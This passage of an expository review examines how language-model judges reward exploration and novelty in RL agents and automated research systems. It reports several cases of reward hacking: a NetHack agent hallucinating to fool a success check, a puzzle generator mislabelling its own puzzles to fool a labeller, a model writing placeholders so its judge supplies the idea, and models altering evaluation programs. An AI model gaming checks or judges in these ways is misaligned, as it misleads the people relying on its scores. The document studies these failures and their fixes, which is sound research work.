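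Most of the errors that Sancaktar and colleagues describe are systematic. GPT-4 confused MiniHack's entrance staircase with the exit, so if the researchers had left it in the images, the reward model could have learned to reward the agent for standing there. The refusals over the horned helmet would have removed labels for images of that character, but wouldn't necessarily have made the other labels wrong. The researchers could fix both problems by editing the images because they had noticed them and could redraw the game. A designer working with a real camera can't redraw the scene.

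On the desk, the main problem was occlusion, where one object hides another. The second camera gave a clearer view of the drawer, and the two-camera version of SENSEI interacted with the drawer more. The one-camera version interacted more with the ball and the blocks, which usually start on the side of the table that its camera shows best. Sancaktar and colleagues note that occlusion makes both the labels and the reward model worse, and suggest labelling short videos could help. Videos would also show the judge whether anything is moving.

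GPT-4's answers from the two cameras matched for 69.7 per cent of the pairs. If each answer is right with probability p, the errors are independent, and every error picks the opposite image, the answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.697 gives p ≈ 0.81, so about 19 per cent of the answers would be wrong. Both answers would be right in about 95 per cent of the matching pairs, so on these assumptions, discarding the mismatches would have cut the error rate to about 5 per cent.

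That would be a large improvement, yet the cleaned labels helped mainly with the drawer and still didn't match the oracle. Losing 30 per cent of the pairs may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The close fit between the oracle's rules and the score may also have contributed more to its advantage than its lack of random noise did.

However, the calculation makes generous assumptions. Some mismatches may reflect differences between the two versions of GPT-4, one for each camera. On the other hand, the oracle had selected the pairs for contrast, and contrasting pairs are usually easier to judge. *RL-VLM-F* found that its judge became more accurate as the difference in progress between the two images grew. Random pairs from the desk might therefore have produced more errors.

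Two answers can also match because both are wrong for the same reason. Müller and Kudenko showed their judge every pairing of 100 sample images in both orders. On the window-opening task, it preferred whichever image came second 94 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. If GPT-4 had such a bias on the desk, swapping the order of the images would reveal it, but adding a second camera wouldn't, because the judge could pick the second image from both angles. *VLM-AR3L* has its second reward model compare each pair of images in both orders and gives no reward unless the answers are consistent. Performance dropped notably without this check.

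Accuracy also varies by task, even for the same judge. *VLM-AR3L* tested ten models on 100 pairs per task. The best model overall was right on 70 to 91 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. A smaller model was right on 90 per cent of pairs for milking a cow and 52 per cent for a robot pushing a football. A designer therefore can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one task will be similar on another.

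Newer models should make fewer of these errors. Sancaktar and colleagues take the oracle's results as a sign that SENSEI will improve as its judges improve. This is plausible for cases where the judge can't see the drawer or misreads a staircase. But a better judge of interest wouldn't necessarily agree more with the oracle, because the oracle's rules only roughly describe what is interesting.

### When nobody can write the rules

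SENSEI's oracle needed a simulator that reports the position and speed of every object, and a short list of things worth doing with them. OMNI's needed a complete list of tasks and a decision about each one. With this much information, a designer could often write a reward for the tasks directly, without a judge. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a judge's errors most easily in environments where a judge is least necessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle won't always be feasible in more complex environments, and that the human labour would not scale.

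The researchers ran into this limit in a simulated kitchen with infinitely many possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 with learning progress and 0 with random choice, both of which used randomly generated tasks. Without an oracle, this count doesn't show whether the tasks were worth learning. It also favours a method that proposes easy tasks, because the researchers evaluated each method only on tasks that had come up in training.

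Sometimes there isn't a single correct answer for an oracle to give. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* also tested ELLM in a simulated house, where a robot moves misplaced objects to their correct places, as determined by a survey of ordinary people. In two of the four rooms, the language model recognised more than 85 per cent of the correct places, but in another it recognised only half. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, and the researchers suggest that the people surveyed had probably disagreed too. People are likely to disagree at least as much about what is interesting.

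People can replace an oracle by labelling a sample of the pairs. *Preference VLM* (2025) did this to train a robot. Labels from a vision-language model alone brought no significant improvement, even after the researchers filtered out those that looked unreliable. The filter depended on a reward model that had learned from the noisy labels, so it amplified some of the errors. A limited amount of human feedback made the vision-language model more reliable, and the adapted model then needed 75 per cent less new feedback on similar tasks.

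A designer can also use a sample of human judgements only to check the judge. A few hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate of its accuracy, and they can include the cases most likely to mislead it, such as a hidden drawer or an arm resting on a handle. But people comparing still images of the desk will share some of GPT-4's difficulties, and their answers won't show how an agent will behave once it maximises the learned reward.

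To measure that, the designer needs tasks that the judge's prompt doesn't mention and a reliable test of success for each. These tests are usually easier to write than rules for what is interesting, because each has to detect only one outcome. SENSEI's desk already has such tests, so the researchers could run the oracle's agent again and count how often it opens the cabinet all the way.

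## Adding an interestingness reward to a task reward

A designer who has a test of success can reward the agent for passing it, and add an interestingness reward to guide the agent until it does. Motif's agent can learn from a weighted sum of this kind:

reward = α₁ · interest + α₂ · task reward

Klissarov and colleagues found that when the task was to maximise *NetHack*'s score, an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better than one trained on either alone. It fought well, like the agent trained only on interest, but used those skills to go deeper into the dungeon, where it collected more gold and points and died sooner. It did best when both rewards had a weight of about 0.1. As the researchers raised the weight on the game's score, performance tended to fall until it matched that of an agent trained on the score alone.

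The same kind of sum had a stranger result on a task whose test of success was faulty.

### Finding the Oracle character

The Oracle is a character deep in *NetHack*'s dungeon, in only one of its two branches. Klissarov and colleagues place the Oracle below the fifth level, and Dharna and colleagues between the fourth and the ninth. The agent gets a task reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. Before Motif, no system had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both the task reward and the interestingness reward, Motif's agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time according to Klissarov and colleagues. Dharna and colleagues report 40 per cent and do not explain the difference.

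When the researchers looked at how the agent was playing, they saw that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned a different routine:

1. It survives, often for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It stays near another monster without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
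4. The hallucination makes the monster's appearance change at random. If the monster comes to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wears off, the game's success check accepts it and the agent collects its 50 points.

The reinforcement learning algorithm found this routine by trial and error. Llama 2, the judge, had only compared pairs of messages from older recordings.

The judge's preferences did make some of the steps more likely. Messages about killing monsters scored highly, and so did the game's questions about whether to eat a corpse, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent trained on those scores has reason to kill monsters and stand over their corpses long before it learns what a yellow mold does. The agent probably learned from the task reward to leave the next monster alone, because killing it would have earned more interestingness reward.

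The weights suggest a similar split between the two rewards. On this task the weight was 10 for the task reward and 0.1 for interest, so a success was worth 500 and a new message with a score of 1.5 was worth 0.15. Close to a success, the task reward far outweighed interest. But with a discount of 0.99, for example, a success 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.02, less than one such message. During the long wait for a mold, the agent would therefore have learned mainly from interest.

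Earlier algorithms had not found the exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected Motif's reward had made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Another explanation might be that Klissarov's team had modified the game to let the agent eat items it otherwise could not. But the agents they trained on the task reward alone, or with random network distillation, did not find the exploit either, which supports the first explanation.

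In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro calls the behaviour *wireheading*, which means tampering with the signal that produces a reward instead of achieving what the signal is meant to detect. The term fits well because the success check relies on how nearby characters appear, and the agent changes how they appear.

### A reworded prompt

Klissarov and colleagues then rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning much. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. They had the judge relabel the same pairs and trained new agents on the combined reward.

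With the new wording, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The success check was unchanged, so a hallucination would still have passed.

A designer could hardly have predicted this from the original prompt or from the reward model's highest-scoring messages. The prompt's hints included going down the stairs, and "You descend the stairs" was among those messages, but the agent trained on those scores stayed upstairs.

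Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the rewording didn't affect the game score because many styles of play can score well, whereas the Oracle task defines success narrowly. Another possibility is that training tends to reinforce whichever route to the 50 points the agent finds first, so a slight change in the value of a few messages could lead to a very different policy.

Two wordings are too few to show how often this happens. In hindsight, "improvement with respect to the goal" arguably puts slightly more emphasis on progress. Even so, a designer who tests one prompt and then tidies its wording has good reason to train and watch the agent again.

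### Which reward was at fault?

Klissarov and colleagues call what happened *misalignment by composition*, meaning bad behaviour that appears when an agent optimises two rewards together, though each alone produces acceptable behaviour. Their experiments allow a fairly direct test of whether the case fits this definition.

| Task reward | Interestingness reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
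| Original check | None | No useful progress towards the Oracle |
| None | Original prompt | To explore, fight and survive |
| Original check | Original prompt | To hallucinate the Oracle on the first level |
| Original check | Reworded prompt | To go down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
| Corrected check | Original prompt | To find the real Oracle, but with a lower success rate |

The last row comes from a version of the task in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. An agent trained with both rewards could still solve it, while one trained on the interestingness reward alone did only slightly better than the agents without Motif.

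The definition fits what training produced, since neither reward led to hallucination alone but the two together did. It fits less well as an account of which behaviour earns more reward. The agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably only because it never learned to succeed. Suppose one policy reaches the real Oracle in 10 per cent of episodes, and another never does the task but hallucinates the Oracle in 30 per cent. The original check gives the second policy three times the reward. The task reward was therefore hackable, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, before anyone added the interestingness reward.

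Adding two rewards together can also make the best policy harmful when the best policy for each reward alone is harmless. For example, a robot waiter might have one reward for speed and another for carrying full cups. With only the speed reward, it rushes about with empty cups, and with only the cup reward, it carries full cups slowly. With both, it may rush about with full cups and spill them. *NetHack* was different because the harmful policy already did well on one of the two rewards, and the agent only lacked the skill to reach it.

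This suggests that the task reward was faulty and that a more capable agent exposed the fault. The best evidence is that, once the check was corrected, the agent could find the real Oracle with the same judge and prompt. If the interestingness reward had been leading the agent away from the Oracle, correcting the check should not have been enough.

The reworded prompt is the best evidence for the opposite reading, that the interestingness reward diverged from the intended task. With the same faulty check, one set of preferences led the agent down the stairs and another kept it on the first level, so the fault alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. An interestingness reward is supposed to guide the agent towards the intended task when the task reward gives little help, and the original one failed to do so.

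Changing either reward removed the behaviour, so neither explains it alone. Correcting the check is the better remedy because it rules out hallucinated successes whatever the judge prefers, while rewording the prompt left the loophole open to later agents. Any system that explores better may find faults that weaker agents never reached, so a designer who adds an interestingness reward should also recheck the task reward, even if it has caused no trouble before.

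### Limiting the bonus

Another precaution is to limit what the agent can earn by exploring. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models learning to solve mathematics problems. In its system, DIVER, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus for differing from the other seven.

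The bonus measures diversity without a judge. One version measures how few sequences of words a solution shares with the others. Another measures the fraction of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others, so a solution with ten formulas, three of which are unique to it, has a diversity of 0.3.

The researchers present the bonus as potential-based shaping, but that leaves the best policy unchanged only if every final state has a potential of zero. In DIVER, the final potential is the diversity of the finished solution, so the whole bonus comes to

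γᵀ · d(solution)

where d is the diversity and T is the length of the solution. Apart from the discount, this is simply a reward for being different, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose the model can use a standard method that is right 30 per cent of the time and has a diversity of 0.1, or an unusual one that is right 20 per cent of the time and has a diversity of 0.9. If the bonus has a weight of 0.2 and we ignore the discount, the standard method earns 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 on average and the unusual one earns 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38.

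DIVER's real protection comes from three simpler rules. It caps the bonus, reduces the bonus's weight during training, and gives it only for correct answers. In the example, the last rule lowers the unusual method's average reward to about 0.24 (0.2 × 1.18), while the standard method still averages about 0.31.

Together, the rules also limit how far the bonus can reduce accuracy. If the bonus for a correct answer can never exceed 0.1, the policy with the highest total reward must produce at least 1/1.1 (about 91 per cent) as many correct answers as the most accurate policy. This figure approaches 100 per cent as the weight shrinks.

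This limit holds if the model maximises the reward as written, but DIVER's model does not quite do that. For each problem, its training algorithm subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct, only the diversity bonuses differ, and the division cancels the bonuses' weight. On easy problems, diversity can therefore drive the training however small its weight is.

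Hu and colleagues tested the bonus without the correctness rule. When they gave it for all answers, or only for wrong ones, the solutions became much longer and accuracy on the test problems fell sharply. The model had learned to write long solutions because they offered more room to be different. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems.

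With the rules in place, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with both diversity measures averaged 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a similar training method without the bonus. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for the method without the bonus.

The correctness rule would not have helped Motif's agent. An agent that has never found the Oracle would get no bonus, so it would lose the guidance it needs to get there. DIVER avoids this because it starts with a model that already solves some of the problems, so there are correct answers to reward. Once Motif's agent did succeed, the faulty check would also have counted hallucinations as correct and given the bonus for them. DIVER's check is reliable because it compares the final answer with a known one.

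Hu and colleagues suggest that future work use a language model to judge diversity. The correctness rule would still apply, but the model being trained could also learn to write correct solutions that only look original to the judge.

### Scores that misread progress

Tasks outside mathematics often have no answer key, so some designers use a vision-language model to score a robot's progress at every step. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a common version, in which CLIP scores how well the camera image matches a written instruction and the designer adds this score to a reward for success.

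One test of how well the score tracked progress used a recording of a simulated robot arm successfully pressing a button from above. A useful score would rise as the arm approached the button, perhaps with some noise. This one swung up and down and often fell as the arm got close, so an agent that followed it could lose reward for moving toward the button.

Part of the problem was that CLIP's internal representations depended more on the camera's viewpoint than on the task. When Zhou and colleagues compared images of five tasks from three viewpoints, the images grouped by viewpoint. Irrelevant movements also tended to get small positive scores, because a picture of a robot arm partly matches any instruction about a robot arm. Over an episode, an agent can collect many of these small rewards without making progress.

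Their system, MARVL, corrects for each problem. It retrains the image network on 500 images to separate the scene from the viewpoint. It divides the task into stages, each with a picture of its goal, and reduces the influence of any visual change that does not point from the starting picture towards the goal. It also sets a threshold from the scores in the first 10,000 steps, when the agent is doing little of value, and gives almost no reward for scores well below that threshold.

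Over five runs on each of eight tasks, MARVL performed about as well as a detailed hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and better at pushing an object and opening a door. Without the threshold, the agent's performance on the button task collapsed during training.

These corrections depend on knowing the goal. A person or an image generator has to supply a picture of each stage, and no such picture exists for "something interesting". The threshold is easier to apply to an interestingness reward, and Motif already uses one, but it doesn't stop an agent from staying where the score is high.

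### Separating exploration from the verdict on success

A designer can ask the model an easier question instead of correcting its score. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that vision-language models are better at judging whether a task is complete than at scoring progress. Their system, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 only to judge success, yes or no, and a separate reward guides exploration.

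The exploration reward comes from a generated video of the robot succeeding at the task. The researchers adapt a video generator with three to five recordings of the task, and it produces a new video at the start of each episode, beginning from the robot's starting position. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the next part of the video and for matching later frames than it has matched before. It earns nothing for standing still, so this design also removes the incentive to hover.

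If the agent never comes close to the final part of the video, VLMeg records a failure without calling the judge, GPT-5.5. Otherwise, VLMeg picks the camera image most similar to that part of the video. GPT-5.5 compares this image with the starting image and a picture of the completed task, then outputs 1 or 0. An output of 1 adds 10 to the reward at every step of the episode.

On 20 images of a robot turning a tap, half of them successes, the judge was right 100 per cent of the time with reference pictures and 42 per cent without them. In all of these images, the arm was in nearly the same position as in a successful demonstration. When the arm was in a different position, the judge mostly answered "no", even with the reference pictures, and recognised only 20 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures. This is why VLMeg chooses the image so carefully, though the samples are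 small and come from one task.

Liu and colleagues also removed each part in turn. With only the exploration reward, the agent could get a high reward by copying the arm's movements without moving the object, and successes were too rare for it to learn efficiently from the verdicts alone. On all 12 simulated tasks, the full system learned better than five other methods based on vision-language models.

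The two signals still have to be balanced after they are separated, because the agent maximises their sum. With a weight of 1 on the verdict instead of 10, the exploration reward dominated, and the agent learned poorly on one of two test tasks and slowly on the other. With a weight of 50, it did well on the first task but became unstable and much worse on the second. Unlike DIVER, VLMeg also rewards exploration in failed episodes. The agent needs this reward at the start, but it means that an empty imitation still gets some reward.

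The arrangement also depends entirely on the judge's verdict. VLMeg shows the judge the moment that looks most like success, which helps when the robot's arm would otherwise hide the result. In *NetHack*, the same rule would pick the moment when the hallucinated monster looked most like the Oracle. A judge given the whole screen might still detect the word "Hallu" in the status line, but one that compared only the characters would make the same mistake as the original check.

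## When the system being judged can write to its judge

A game agent can influence a judge only through the states it reaches. SENSEI's robot arm may find a position that the reward model overrates, but it can't add a caption to the camera image. Even the *NetHack* agent that hallucinated the Oracle had to kill and eat a monster to change what the success check detected. When a language model produces a program or a research idea, the judge reads the work along with whatever the model has written about it. The model can easily add a sentence claiming that the work is original, and if the judge believes it, the score goes up without any change to the work.

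This can happen even if no one trains the model to mislead. A model asked for something new may well describe its answer as new, whether or not it is. Any process that keeps high-scoring answers will keep those whose descriptions the judge accepted.

### False labels in a puzzle archive

Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, describe this happening in ACES, a system that uses a language model to write Python puzzles meant to be both hard and varied. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an answer. One accepts only a list of eight-character strings that together spell out the number 8⁸⁸.

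ACES measures difficulty by having a solver model attempt each puzzle 50 times. It discards the puzzle if every attempt fails, and otherwise scores it by the share of attempts that fail. To track variety, it has a labelling model tag each puzzle with the skills it needs, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and hashing. Every combination of skills has its own place in an archive, and the aim is to fill as many places as possible.

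In each round, ACES picks a combination of skills at random, finds the three nearest combinations that already have puzzles, and shows the generator one puzzle from each. It then asks for new puzzles that need the chosen skills. In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles but listed the chosen skills in their descriptions anyway. The labeller accepted these lists and assigned the puzzles to rare combinations. Puzzles there have few neighbours, so ACES often reused the mislabelled ones as examples, and misleading descriptions spread to later puzzles.

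Dharna and colleagues add that the problem appeared when the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator put a comment above its code claiming that the puzzle needed, for example, tree traversal, and the labeller repeated the claim. Most of the archive filled up, so the system seemed to be producing a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

The generator's weights never changed. Its prompt named the skills, so it could easily write a description that listed them even when the puzzle didn't need them. The selection pressure came from the archive, which kept and reused whatever the labeller accepted.

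The two accounts of the repair differ slightly. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers showed the labeller only the code, so its labels had to reflect what the program did. In the published version of ACES, the labeller also reads a new description, which a separate step writes without any mention of the target skills. Either way, the labeller no longer relies on the generator's description of its own puzzle.

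The labeller still made mistakes. On 60 puzzles that the researchers had tagged themselves, 71 per cent of its tags were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the tags it should have found. Pourcel and colleagues therefore also measured variety in a way that ACES had not used in its search. They used other networks to convert each puzzle into a list of numbers, then calculated how far apart the puzzles were. ACES did better than the simpler methods on this measure too. A method that had searched for variety using one of these networks did well on that network's measure but much less well on the others.

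The difficulty score is harder to fake because it comes from running code, but it could still be faked in principle by a puzzle that accepts answers at random one time in 50. Such a puzzle would have about a 64 per cent chance of being "solved" at least once in 50 attempts, and if it was, it would usually look extremely hard. The researchers did not see this happen.

### Judging whether a research question is new

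The repair worked because a puzzle's code is separate from the generator's description of it. Until someone carries out a research idea, a description is all there is to show the judge.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested how well language models judge novelty under these conditions. They studied research questions, which are easier to compare than full ideas because a judge doesn't have to assess a method. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 highly cited computer science papers had addressed. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

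GPT-5.5 did best. Its highest-scoring question out of five averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the question from the paper. When the judges scored questions one at a time, both put GPT-5.5's best question ahead in 27 per cent of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When they scored the questions side by side, this rose to 49 per cent. The model had the advantage of five attempts against one in both settings, so this can't explain the increase.

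Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from the model.

| Less obvious question | GPT-5.5's | The paper's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on only 60 per cent of the pairs, so novelty is partly a matter of opinion. But each expert agreed with each judge even less often, on 22 to 40 per cent of the pairs, and the experts and the judges tended towards opposite verdicts.

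The experts said that many of the generated questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The judges could detect this when asked. Gemini and DeepSeek rated the paper's question as less tied to its sources in 82 and 90 per cent of the 50 pairs, respectively. But this weakness didn't lower their novelty scores for the generated questions enough to matter.

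When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the generator's prompt, Gemini wrote broader questions, as the experts confirmed. Gemini also judged the questions, and their average score for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46. A model trained to raise that score could therefore learn to write narrower questions, which is the opposite of what the experts wanted.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. The papers' questions had the benefit of hindsight, because they came from research that had already succeeded. The judges' own scores also seem likely to have determined which of GPT-5.5's five questions the experts saw, which would have favoured questions that the judges overrate. Still, nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 had trained on these judges' scores, so the disagreement appears to have existed before any optimisation.

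Model-written reviews of finished papers seem to have a related weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

### The same ideas before and after the experiments

Human experts can also overrate an idea they have only read about. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed a mix of human and model-written ones without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel but slightly less feasible.

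Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing who or what had produced the idea. The scores below are out of 10.

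| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on all four measures. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, even on novelty, although the ideas themselves had stayed essentially the same. They ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that people had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the model's ideas were worse.

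Poor execution doesn't seem to be the reason. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully the projects followed the original ideas. The researchers made about three changes per project, all to details such as the choice of dataset.

One kind of change, replacing a human study with automatic scoring, does show how a proposal can earn credit for work that nobody will do. The model tended to propose large studies with experts or native speakers. One reviewer thought such a study "could be a major contribution" of an idea about cultural differences. The researcher who carried out the idea used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of a human study. Six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas lost a human study in this way. But the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly further than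 those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out.

They attribute more of the drop to what reviewers could see. Before the experiments, reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards they knew whether it had worked, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements. In most cases, scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. For the model's ideas, excitement before the experiments was moderately negatively correlated with excitement afterwards.

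All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, and newer models may propose better ones. But the reviewers were experts, so the result raises doubts about any score based only on the written idea, including one from a more capable judge.

### Rewarding ideas with a judge's verdict

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. The model receives a research question from a published paper and proposes a way to answer it. The judge compares the proposal with the paper's own idea and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the main contribution and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this comparison over asking about novelty because they considered language models better at recognising similarity. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it shouldn't have been able to recall them.

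The judge needed more than 50 versions of its prompt because the model kept finding ways to exploit it. Some were familiar, such as writing very long ideas or keeping them so vague that they could match almost anything. In the strangest, the model left the idea out and wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge could see the question and the real answer, and it filled in the missing idea while reasoning. It then compared its own idea with the paper's, found a good match and rewarded the model.

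Unlike the ACES generator's output, which included a claim that could be checked against the code, the placeholder contained no claim. It worked because the judge is also a language model and tends to complete unfinished text, so the output could change what the judge did with the text as well as how it assessed it.

Salimi's team replaced the single judge with three copies of a model. Two act as analysts, comparing the proposal with the paper's method and discussing the comparison, and the third acts as an evaluator and makes the final decision. The team tested each design on 177 proposals from earlier training runs, which seven experts had labelled. Of the proposals that received a reward, 85 per cent deserved it under the single judge and all of them did under the final design. However, the final design recognised only 30 per cent of the good proposals.

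Strictness is sensible here because missing a good idea slows learning, while rewarding a bad one teaches the model to produce more like it. But the test doesn't rule out further exploits. A judge that approves 30 per cent of the good proposals and none of the bad ones can have approved at most 53 of the 177, so a true error rate of around 5 per cent could have gone unnoticed. The proposals also came from models trained against earlier judges, and a model trained against the new judge can search for weaknesses that none of those proposals exploit.

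On 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts gave the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model. The trained model also scored higher for effectiveness (3.38 compared with 2.93) but lower for feasibility (3.13 compared with 3.29). It wrote ten ideas per question and chose the one it rated most novel, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

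The experts' ratings are better evidence than the judge's own scores, because the experts had no part in the training. However, nobody carried out the ideas, so they have passed only the same kind of test that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas passed before the experiments.

### Rewarding ideas with experimental results

The alternative is to run the experiment and use the result as the reward. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which one model proposes a change to a training program, a model writes the code, and a cluster of processors runs it. They used it to train a small language model to a target accuracy as quickly as possible, and to improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning. An eloquent proposal doesn't raise the reward, which depends only on how well the modified program performs.

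They first tried evolutionary search, giving the model earlier ideas and their results and prompting it for improvements or something different. After at most ten rounds, the best idea for the mathematics problem reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent for the starting program and 68.8 per cent for the best student in a Stanford course. On the speed problem, search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1.

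They then used the results as a reward to train Qwen3-30B, the model that proposed the ideas. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25 to 34 per cent over 40 rounds, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. But the accuracy of the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On the speed problem, the number of ideas that were versions of the same two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 by the end.

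The training worked as designed. A safe idea that always runs earns more reward on average than an ambitious one that usually fails, so the model learned to propose safe ideas. It also learned to reason for less time before answering, probably because ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run. The researchers wanted one breakthrough but rewarded the average, so the reward diverged from the intended task even though every measurement was real. Early attempts to reward variety or longer answers brought no clear gains.

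Real measurements can be hacked too. During early development on the speed problem, models several times changed the program so that it could see the words it had to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and made the program predict one word at a time in the final test. On the mathematics problem, they kept the evaluation code in a separate file that the system could not open or change. The search chose its winners on the same data it used to report their accuracy, so the 69.4 per cent is probably a little too high.

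An effective idea doesn't have to be interesting, either. The best mathematics result came from a simpler version of the standard algorithm with carefully tuned settings. The researchers suggest adding novelty and interestingness to the reward in future, which would bring back the problem of how to judge those qualities.

### Using a judge as a filter

Experiments are expensive, so even a researcher who distrusts the judge might use it to decide which ideas to test. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, give the best evidence for this use, along with a warning. They registered their main tests in advance, and they could check every hypothesis exactly because they used two existing tables of machine-learning results. A typical hypothesis is that a certain change to a network helps more when another part of the network has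 a particular setting.

To measure surprise, they asked a panel of other models how likely every possible hypothesis was, and corrected the answers for systematic errors. A run's score is

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's corrected probability. A true hypothesis that the panel gave a 30 per cent chance adds 0.7, and a false one with the same chance subtracts 0.3. A model can't raise this score by describing a hypothesis as surprising.

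In the successful method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts 30 hypotheses, then selects 10 in a separate call, with instructions to keep those it considers at least 55 per cent likely but expects other models to put below 50 per cent. Compared with asking for 10 hypotheses directly, this raised R by 1.77 per run over 24 runs and the share of true hypotheses from 79 to 83 per cent. Sonnet's choices gave an R of 2.87, compared with 1.32 for 10 chosen at random from the same drafts.

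The gain depends on a few hypotheses that kept recurring, and allowing for this widens the 90 per cent interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The gain is also no longer clearly above zero when measured against Sonnet's own expectations instead of the panel's. Sonnet's selections don't match the instructions very well either. It had separately rated only 27 per cent of the hypotheses it kept as at least 55 per cent likely, compared with 45 per cent of those it dropped. The step selected well, but the reason is not fully understood, and Yang and Shi confirmed the result with only one model on one of the tables.

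In the same study, Claude Opus acted as an optimiser, revising the instructions and steps for generating hypotheses to raise a judge's ratings of their novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46 to 68 per cent. For example, when Opus generated hypotheses for the second table, their rating rose from 8.17 to 9.96 out of 20, while the share that were true fell from 90 to 42 per cent.

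The revised instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious. On the first table, these two kinds were true most often. On the second table, the remaining hypotheses were also less accurate than those of the same kind from the original method.

Persuasive writing was only part of the cause. When Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation attached to each hypothesis, the judge still preferred the optimised sets in four of six comparisons. The hypotheses themselves sounded less obvious, often because they were false. Hiding the generator's comments, as in ACES, would therefore not have solved the problem. The evidence comes from a single optimisation run, though the drop appeared with all three models that used its instructions.

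So judged novelty can be a usable filter, but testing the ideas afterwards doesn't guarantee that it is. Testing can reject bad ideas that passed the filter, but good ideas that the filter removed never get tested. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good and a laboratory can test 20. A random choice would include 2 good ones on average. If good ideas are twice as likely as bad ones to pass the filter, the laboratory tests about 3.6 good ideas. If they are half as likely, it tests about 1, and the results don't show that a random choice would have done better.

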